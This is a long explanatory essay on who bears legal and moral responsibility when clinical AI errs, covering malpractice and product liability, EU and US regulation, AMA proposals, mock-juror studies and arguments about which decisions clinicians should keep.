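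Legal liability here means having to compensate the patient. Agyei separates it from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. For example, a medical board could discipline a doctor whom no patient has sued, and a regulator could order a company to correct its software without deciding who owes the patient money. AI complicates all four. An identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, as Sánchez points out, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread across its developers, the organisations that install it and the people who use it.

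### One missed cancer, three defendants

Suppose a woman goes for a screening mammogram. The hospital's AI doesn't mark a faint tumour, and the radiologist clears the image. Fourteen months later she finds a lump. The cancer has reached her lymph nodes and she needs chemotherapy. She could sue the radiologist, the hospital, the developer or all three.

Her claim against the radiologist would be for negligence. She would have to show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused her harm by doing so. In a civil case, each of these has to be more likely than not. The standard is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, and both sides normally call expert witnesses to say what that is. Under England's Bolam test, from a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have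 accepted what they did, although a judge can reject a practice that has no logical basis.

A radiologist who misses a cancer is not automatically negligent. In the British eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers working without AI found a median of 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. If three in ten competent readers would also have missed the tumour, the radiologist has a reasonable defence. The software's failure to flag the tumour is a much weaker defence, because the radiologist's job was to read the whole image.

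The woman also has to prove causation. If 70 of every 100 women with a tumour like hers would have avoided chemotherapy had a radiologist found it at screening, she would probably succeed on this point. If only 40 would have avoided it, she would fail in England and in some US states, because she would probably have needed chemotherapy anyway. Other states would let her claim for the lost chance of avoiding it.

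The patient has two ways to hold the hospital liable. Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, but this may not help her in the United States, where many radiologists are independent contractors. She could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance because it installed the AI without testing it on local patients or ignored a warning that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

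Causation would also be difficult to prove, because a single clinic can need most of a year to detect even a substantial fall in sensitivity. If the AI had deteriorated ten weeks before her mammogram, even a hospital that monitored it carefully would probably not have known. A hospital that had received a specific warning and done nothing would be much easier to sue.

Her claim against the developer would be for product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, since a program with 80% sensitivity misses one cancer in five when it works as advertised. In many American states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The program might have flagged her tumour if its threshold had been lower, but the developer would reply that a lower threshold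 also produces more false alarms, as it did in the GEMINI study.

She could also argue that the developer failed to warn of a problem, such as the program performing poorly on her hospital's machines. Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, the developer normally owes that warning to the doctor, not the patient. She would then have to show that a proper warning would have changed what the radiologist did.

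American developers can also argue that software is not a product, which some courts have accepted, or that federal law blocks the claim. If the FDA approved a device through its most demanding process, premarket approval, patients generally can't use state law to challenge the approved design or warnings. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier route, 510(k) clearance, which usually doesn't block such claims.

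| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have recalled her, and earlier treatment would probably have spared her the chemotherapy | Other competent readers would have missed it |
| Hospital | Its employee was negligent, or it chose, installed or monitored the AI carelessly and this led to the miss | The radiologist was a contractor; better monitoring would not have helped in time |
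| Developer | The program had a defective design or lacked a warning, and this led to the miss | Every program misses some cancers; the radiologist made the decision |

The defences partly contradict each other, because the developer can blame the radiologist, the radiologist can blame the hospital for installing the system poorly, and the hospital can blame the developer. A court can divide the damages among several defendants, but the patient still has to prove a case against at least one. To do so, she may need the AI's output, the software version and the threshold in use on the day, none of which she has. She may not even know that the hospital used AI. Agyei's proposed framework therefore includes telling patients about the use of AI and giving them a route to redress, though Agyei does not present these as duties the law already imposes everywhere.

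### When following the AI exposes the doctor

In the missed cancer case, the radiologist and the AI agreed. A doctor who disagrees with an AI has a different legal problem. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses it using eight combinations of three factors: whether the AI's advice matched standard care, whether it was correct for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

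| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Result for the patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
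| Unusual care | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
| Unusual care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

The doctor risks liability in only two of the eight situations. In both, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. A doctor who gives standard care is probably not liable, even when the AI correctly advised something else.

Liability rules can discourage doctors from taking good advice from an AI. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, and that every wrong choice causes an injury. If the doctors always follow the AI, 20 patients are injured and all 20 may have a claim. If the doctors always reject it, 80 patients are injured and none has a good claim. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do, which gives up much of its potential benefit.

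The incentive is probably weaker for diagnosis than for treatment. If an AI suggests an extra scan that most doctors wouldn't order, following the suggestion will seldom injure anyone seriously, so the doctor risks little. The risk is obvious if the AI suggests an unusually high dose of a toxic drug.

The standard of care can also change, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it may come to include AI. If most competent doctors came to follow a program's advice on some question, that advice would be standard care, and a doctor who ignored it or didn't use the program could be negligent. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2024) had already addressed liability for not using AI, as well as for using it, in its priorities for state legislation.

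Price and colleagues offered doctors four suggestions. The first listed in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* is to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it. They also wanted professional societies to evaluate algorithms, because FDA review gives only some assurance of quality, and doctors to press for safeguards when their hospitals buy AI, according to HealthExec. Finally, they suggested that doctors ask their malpractice insurers how their policies cover AI.

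### How jurors judge these cases

Juries usually decide American malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may not reason as legal scholars expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave each member of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

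When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted its advice than towards those who rejected it, as Price and colleagues had predicted. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable leniency. Jurors may therefore do less than the table suggests to deter doctors from following good but unusual advice.

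A later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), is closer to the case of the missed cancer. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
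|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that found an abnormality the radiologist had missed hurt the radiologist's defence by 14 to 17 points, but an AI that also missed it gave no statistically clear help. A radiologist who installs AI therefore takes on a new legal risk without much new protection. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected just over half of the safety-net alerts. Most of those rejections were probably right, but each leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use if a cancer appeared later. Some radiologists may respond by recalling more healthy women.

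The last row of the table suggests a partial remedy. Most of a screening program's alerts are false, and jurors who knew this about the brain bleed program were far less critical of the radiologist for overruling it. The effect was much smaller for cancer.

In both experiments, people read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury because the parties settle, but lawyers settle with a jury's likely verdict in mind, so these attitudes could affect many of those claims too.

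### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have mostly tried to prevent harm by requiring oversight, and have left compensation to other laws. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build in ways to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system. It also mentions automation bias by name, and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. A separate article requires hospitals and other organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

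These duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later than the Act originally set. Until then, the EU's medical device regulation remains the main safety law for these products.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Incorrect AI advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output critically. A hospital could formally comply with Article 14 and still have radiologists who miss findings that the AI doesn't mark.

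The EU AI Act doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation from the hospital or the developer. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further in changing the rules for claims against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so the developer of a mammogram program can't use the American argument that software isn't one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

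A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
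- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. If the defect came from a later update under the developer's control, it can't escape liability by arguing that the program had no defect when it was released.

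Under the directive, if a defective program and a careless radiologist both contributed to the missed cancer, the radiologist's share of the fault doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer can seek a contribution from the radiologist afterwards. A developer also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

Under these rules, a missed cancer doesn't by itself make the software defective. A program that misses one cancer in five and clearly discloses this may still provide all the safety that people can expect. The directive is most useful to a patient who suspects that the software fell short of its stated performance but can't prove it without the developer's records. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements could also help her case, because those requirements might count as mandatory safety rules.

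The new directive will not cover some patients because of when their hospital bought the software. A program bought in 2025 stays under the previous directive, from 1985, unless the developer substantially modifies it. A major software update can count as a substantial modification.

### Can the clinician check the software's reasoning?

American federal law uses a doctor's ability to check software to decide which software the FDA regulates. Under an act of Congress from 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

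- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other equipment that acquires signals, such as an electrocardiograph.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

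A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is always a medical device. A chatbot that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses could avoid regulation as a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its suggestions.

The FDA explains this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The software should describe in plain language which data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and how well it performed in validation. It should also point out when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The FDA doubts that professionals have time to review the basis of advice in an emergency. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules just because software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

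Meeting this test doesn't determine who is liable if something goes wrong, but a developer whose product meets it can argue that the doctor had everything needed to catch the mistake. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because doctors can miss errors even when they are able to check for them. Physicians using CORA, the dermatology system, could read the passages behind its answers and still sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

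According to the AMA, a federal rule against discrimination in health care also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it. A single physician probably could not have discovered the bias in the program that predicted health spending, since finding it took a comparison of almost 50,000 patients.

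### The American Medical Association's proposals

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that install AI separate responsibilities for preventing harm (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The reasoning, as Vaidya (2026) summarises it in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that much of how companies build AI and hospitals install it is outside physicians' control, so nobody should expect physicians to act as the safeguard between the AI and the patient.

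The underlying principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. In the case of the missed cancer, the developer knows how the program performed on different machines, the hospital knows which machines it has and whether it recalibrated the thresholds, and the radiologist can see the image. Under this principle, the developer should be accountable for a failure caused by a known problem with one manufacturer's machines if it kept quiet about the problem, and the hospital should be accountable if it ignored a warning. The radiologist should be accountable if the tumour was plain to see.

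The AMA has held this view for years. An earlier policy, which Nashville Medical News reproduces, would assign liability through the design, development, validation and implementation of a system. It would hold anyone who requires doctors to use an AI responsible for the consequences, and hold developers of autonomous systems responsible for misdiagnoses. This principle is easiest to apply to those developers, since no clinician reviews the individual case.

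*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal costs. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 40% responsible and the hospital 60%. Without such a clause, the developer pays $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million.

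The patient receives the same amount with or without the clause, as long as the hospital can pay. The clause mainly affects safety, because the developer can fix the program for every hospital at once but saves no money by doing so. A developer might reply that it can't control how each hospital uses its product, and that a hospital can ask for a lower price for taking the risk. A large health system may be able to negotiate this, but a small practice probably can't and may accept the terms without much thought. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026) opens with a physician clicking "I agree" on an update to clinical software.

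*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Under its proposals, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

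The AMA's best example is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician cannot check what data it used. It would be unfair to blame the physician for that. The case for protecting physicians is weaker when the AI reads a mammogram, because the radiologist has the same image as the program.

The shield's scope would also depend on what "as intended" means. If a developer's instructions tell radiologists to read every image fully before they look at the AI's marks, a radiologist who missed a visible tumour may not have followed them, in which case the shield would not apply. If the instructions only require a radiologist to open the program and consider its output, the shield could cover much careless reading.

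### Objections from the other parties

State medical boards have taken nearly the opposite position. The Federation of State Medical Boards issued principles that, as Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA describes them in Law360, would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. This would give the patient an obvious person to sue, but it would leave nobody else with a financial reason to fix a bad program. Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Law360 he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that some liability should fall on developers, and on hospitals that buy and install AI poorly.

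According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in an opaque system are hard to identify from outside. That is a reasonable argument about the model itself, but developers can't see everything that affects its performance either. In GEMINI, a software change in the hospital's own X-ray machines was one possible cause of the rise in recall recommendations.

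AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Monitoring rules also affect liability, because a company that doesn't have to collect performance data after launch will have less to disclose when a patient sues.

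AI agents have intensified the disagreement. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. Tanner reports that hospitals worry an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. At present, the health system would be responsible.

The main danger for patients is that the exemptions add up. If a statute protects the physician, a contract protects the developer, and the hospital shows that it chose and monitored the product sensibly, the woman with the missed cancer has nobody left to sue. Her lawyers would have reason to oppose protecting physicians unless another defendant clearly takes over the liability and has the money or insurance to pay. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance partly meets that condition. But its proposal would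 still leave the patient worse off if she had to replace a fairly ordinary malpractice claim with a product liability claim, which needs expensive evidence about how the software works.

### Claims and insurance so far

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so Mello and Guha looked at software more generally in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They found 51 American cases in which software was involved in a physical injury, which gives a radiologist or hospital little guidance in deciding how to use a new program.

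In a case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, a family sued over the death of a patient who had been screened with a tool that looks for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement therefore helped to defeat the family's claim against the developer, whereas an indemnification clause only moves the cost between companies. Under the new European directive, a contract with a clinic could not limit the developer's liability to the patient in this way, though the family would still have to prove a defect.

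Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks American courts are moving in the other direction and concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama decision doesn't refute this, because Hilbert is describing AI cases in general and one state's ruling on one contract doesn't bind other states. But in medicine a licensed professional normally makes the final decision, which gives developers a defence they lack in many other uses of AI.

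If an autonomous system harms a patient, for example by wrongly clearing a mammogram that no radiologist sees, its developer can't defend itself by saying that a doctor made the decision. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep a doctor in the process even if the doctor adds little to safety.

Doctronic, whose AI takes part in prescription renewals in Utah, has instead bought malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this as a possible sign that technology companies are starting to accept some of the liability, particularly for partly autonomous products, and says that Utah is considering shared liability. It is early to call this a trend. Doctronic's AI handles a narrow task and was still under full physician review when the company reported its early results, both of which make the risk easier to insure. An insurer would find it much harder to price a policy for an AI that diagnoses any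 patient who walks in, because it would have few past claims to estimate the cost from.

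## Which clinical decisions should remain a person's responsibility?

Liability law determines who pays after an injury, but not which decisions people should keep. Many doctors say a person must remain "responsible", which can mean three things. A clinician might do a task herself, such as reading a scan. She might have authority over the decision, so that she can overrule the software's recommendation. Or she might have to answer for the result by explaining it to the patient, accepting blame if she was careless, and putting right what she can.

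Software can separate making a decision from being responsible for it. In the second phase of Utah's prescription programme, an AI would send renewals to the pharmacy under a physician's name before any physician had looked at them. The AI would do the task and make the decision, and the physician would presumably have to answer for it. In an essay on KevinMD (2026), a doctor complains that medicine was already moving this way without AI. Productivity targets, staffing limits and insurers' approval rules shape a patient's care, but the physician still signs the chart and carries the malpractice risk.

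People can also disagree about who had authority. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide. If staff nearly always followed it, the two accounts would differ little in practice.

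Formal authority can have very little practical effect in hospitals too. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) reports on fieldwork in four hospitals. In one case, physicians and an AI reached diagnoses together. In another, staff knew they were supposed to oversee the AI, but they contributed little critical judgement because they trusted it naively and didn't understand how it worked.

### The case for leaving treatment to clinicians

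Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the clinician's role in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. They think treatment is different because it often has no single correct answer.

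A guideline may recommend a blood thinner for an elderly man with an irregular heartbeat because it lowers his risk of a stroke, but the drug also raises his risk of serious bleeding. If he lives alone and fears a bleed more than a stroke, his doctor might reasonably advise against the drug. Parsons and Rodman argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

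Their argument has several parts, and better software would weaken some of them. Fitting a treatment to the man's circumstances mostly takes ability. A system could ask where he lives and what he fears, and take the answers into account. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that in 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. Real patients may be less forthcoming than simulated ones, but nothing suggests that only a person could ever learn these facts.

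Parsons and Rodman also argue that having a stake in the outcome changes how a clinician decides. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will think about which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. Researchers could test part of this argument, the prediction that doctors with a stake make better decisions. A stake can also make a decision worse, as when a doctor who fears a lawsuit orders a scan the patient doesn't need.

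Even if a system accurately estimates the man's chances of a stroke and a bleed, its estimates don't determine which one he should prefer to risk. The authority to make that choice belongs mainly to him. This is a good reason not to let software overrule him, but a weaker reason to insist that a doctor take part. Doctors have a separate claim to be involved, because they can refuse to provide a harmful treatment and may notice that a relative is pressuring him.

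Someone must answer for the decision, however good the software becomes. That could be a hospital or a company instead of a doctor, although neither would know the man. Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. A doctor who approves a hundred AI treatment plans in an afternoon would not meet that condition. Their argument therefore supports giving doctors fewer decisions and enough time to think about them, rather than requiring a signature on everything.

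### When a required check does harm

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued the opposite in JAMA. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to become better at medicine's cognitive tasks than physicians, with or without AI. If so, a physician who checks the AI's work could make it worse. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

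Simple arithmetic shows how a check can add errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of those, but also changes 2% of the 980 correct decisions to wrong ones, which adds about 20 errors. The total rises from 20 to 30. In general, if the software is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct decisions, then:

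errors with review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of errors only if w is less than ce / (1 − e). The table shows this limit for a reviewer who catches half of the software's errors.

| Software's error rate | Most correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

The reviewer has to override the software less readily as it improves. That may be difficult, because people tend to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

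The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the 10 errors the reviewer corrected would have killed someone, and the 20 new ones only led to unnecessary blood tests, the review was well worth doing.

A physician's check also takes time, and the delay can harm patients. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose physicians adjusted the dose in the usual way took more than 56. Insulin suits this approach because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose is right. The physician's time also costs money and could go to patients whose treatment is harder to decide.

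### What the argument has to show

Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another, so supporters of autonomous AI need evidence for each task they want to hand over. Most of the evidence in the JAMA article comes from simulated cases, as its authors concede. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that much of it also measures steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, rather than patient outcomes. For example, in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the AI improved diagnoses and treatment plans without a clear effect on treatment failure. Ranji wants comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety, patients' experience and unintended consequences.

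Zahran and colleagues set out five stages of evidence for AI in neurology: testing on old data, validation at other sites, prospective use, monitored deployment, and controlled evidence that patients benefit. A system doesn't have to pass through the stages in order, but each stage supports only certain claims. In one randomised trial of 243 stroke patients, software that spotted blocked arteries and alerted the team helped doctors remove clots 11 minutes sooner, but the trial did not establish that the patients recovered better.

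To justify removing the clinician from a task, a trial would have to compare real patients whom the AI treats alone with patients whose clinicians use the same AI. It would also have to be large enough to detect rare but serious mistakes. Emanuel and his co-authors point out that rules on liability and payment make such trials difficult. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't count against autonomous AI, but hospitals still don't have the information they need.

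### Is anyone responsible for what a learning machine does?

If a clinician no longer reviews a decision, it may be unclear whom to blame when it goes wrong. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is to blame. People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she takes on responsibility when she switches it on. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But neither can predict what a machine will do if it learns from examples and changes as it operates.

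Matthias gives the example of a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer cells and is intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear in advance. A hospital could make an expert responsible by having them verify every result, but a hospital with such an expert would not need the program.

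Whoever chose to use the software can be held responsible for its errors. A clinic may not know which cases its software will miss, but if it knows that the software misses 13 of every 100 and uses it anyway, it has accepted that rate. Doctors make the same kind of choice when they prescribe a drug with a known rate of side effects. Matthias objects, correctly, that a statistic is no guarantee against an error, but patients hold doctors responsible for choosing reasonable risks, not for guaranteeing results.

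The reply works less well for a failure that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias compares such a failure to a Mars vehicle falling into a hole in a sandstorm through no fault of its operator. Society blames nobody and shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A patient could likewise receive compensation without anyone being at fault.

Much clinical software also differs from the machines that worried Matthias most, because its maker controls when its behaviour changes. The AI models used in the PRAIM study changed only when the company released an update. The company could therefore test each version first, even though nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters why it gave a particular output.

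Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to the person affected, who answers to the public, and who has a duty to prevent the next failure. A compensation fund would pay a patient whose cancer the software missed, but it wouldn't explain why the software missed it or make anyone fix the software.

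### Blaming the nearest person

People can also blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Elish's clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and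 had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots.

A radiologist who must review hundreds of AI-cleared scans is in a similar position, since she has little time to notice a rare failure in a system she didn't design. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink" (*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*). The AMA and DiMe point out that physicians remain responsible even though they can't always see a system's limits and failure modes. Christopher Myers, a business school professor quoted in Medical Economics, compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

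Elish's cases don't show how often people misplace the blame, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. The operators in them also made real mistakes, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and people blamed the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software.

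The experiments with mock jurors only partly support her argument in medicine. Participants judged radiologists more harshly only when the AI had found the abnormality. In those cases the radiologist had a useful warning, so some extra blame may be fair, unless most of the AI's warnings are false.

### Sharing responsibility

An alternative is to hold people responsible for what they knew and could have changed. The AMA framework that Bruce describes applies this older and broader moral principle to the law. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, by Smith, Birchley and Ives, reconsiders clinicians' personal responsibility now that software companies also influence decisions that clinicians used to lead.

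People should answer for what they could reasonably have found out as well as what they knew. Otherwise, a hospital that never monitors its software would have less to answer for than one that checks every month, because it would know less about the software's failures.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to a failure, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Suppose a developer forgets to warn hospitals that its program performs poorly on one make of scanner, and a patient's cancer goes unnoticed at a hospital where nobody is assigned to read such warnings. The developer can truthfully say that a warning would have made no difference, and the hospital that it never received one.

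Judging each party by its own duty avoids this. The developer should have sent the warning and the hospital should have had someone to read it, so both failed, whatever the other did. People need to assign these duties before anything goes wrong. The patient also needs one person who will explain what happened, even if that person did nothing wrong, because she shouldn't have to work out which of three organisations to ask.

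### What patients want

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, thinks patients with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Survey evidence seems to support his view. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,237 people on six continents about examinations with a camera inside the gut. Of those surveyed, 92.3% emphasised the need for a specialist's oversight, and 75.5% supported using AI to help analyse the images.

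The 92.3% agreed that when AI assists physicians, "the physician should always remain responsible for the decision". Someone could agree with this and still not mind whether the physician rechecks every image. The statement also covered only AI that assists physicians, not autonomous systems.

Ahmad and colleagues also asked who should be liable if an endoscopist using AI makes an error. They put nearly the same question to 476 endoscopists.

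| Who should be liable | Patient survey | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Hospital | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| AI manufacturer | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Insurance company or other | 5.2% | 13.7% |

The endoscopists were more likely than the public to hold endoscopists liable, and much less likely to hold the hospital liable. Both groups had to pick one answer, so nobody could choose shared responsibility.

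The "patients" were members of an online panel who answered in English in mid-2023. About half were 30 or younger, and only a quarter had ever had an endoscopy, although people with and without stomach or bowel problems gave similar answers. Only 27.8% thought that an AI could be better at diagnosis than an experienced endoscopist, so most didn't face the hard choice of whether they would still want a physician to decide if that made a mistake more likely. A better survey would give them error rates to compare, such as 5 missed cancers in 100 when the AI decides alone and 7 in 100 when a doctor can overrule it.

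### Clearing a normal scan

A woman's fears and home life don't affect whether her mammogram shows a tumour, so Parsons and Rodman's argument hardly applies to clearing a normal scan. People should choose the threshold for clearing a scan, because that involves a value judgement, but a screening programme can choose it once for everyone and publish its reasons.

There is not yet enough evidence to let software clear scans without a radiologist. According to epocrates, even Emanuel and his co-authors treat radiology as an exception that works best when people and AI collaborate, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. A programme could reasonably accept as few misses as PRAIM's radiologists found among the examinations tagged normal, but it would first need a randomised trial in which nobody reads those examinations and researchers count the cancers that appear later. If the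 trial went well, software could clear the scans, and the programme and the developer should be held responsible for the misses. Putting a radiologist's name on the report for an image they never saw would create a moral crumple zone, in which the radiologist is blamed for the software's mistakes.

### Renewing a stable prescription

Renewing a prescription is a good candidate for automation because it continues a decision that a clinician and a patient have already made, and delay can do harm. But the prescription must still suit the patient. A woman who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for five years may now be pregnant, or may be so dizzy from it that she would rather accept a higher risk of stroke.

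Software can ask about the pregnancy and the dizziness, and for some medicines it must also check recent blood tests. If nothing has changed, it could renew the prescription on its own once a trial has shown that patients do as well as they do under ordinary care. If something has changed, a clinician should discuss her treatment with her. According to epocrates, a September 2026 position paper from the American College of Physicians calls for autonomous uses of AI to be rare, low in risk and within reach of a clinician. Renewals of some medicines could meet that standard. The company that runs the software should be responsible for any necessary question the software fails to ask, and the original prescriber should be responsible for the treatment plan.

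### Stopping life-prolonging treatment

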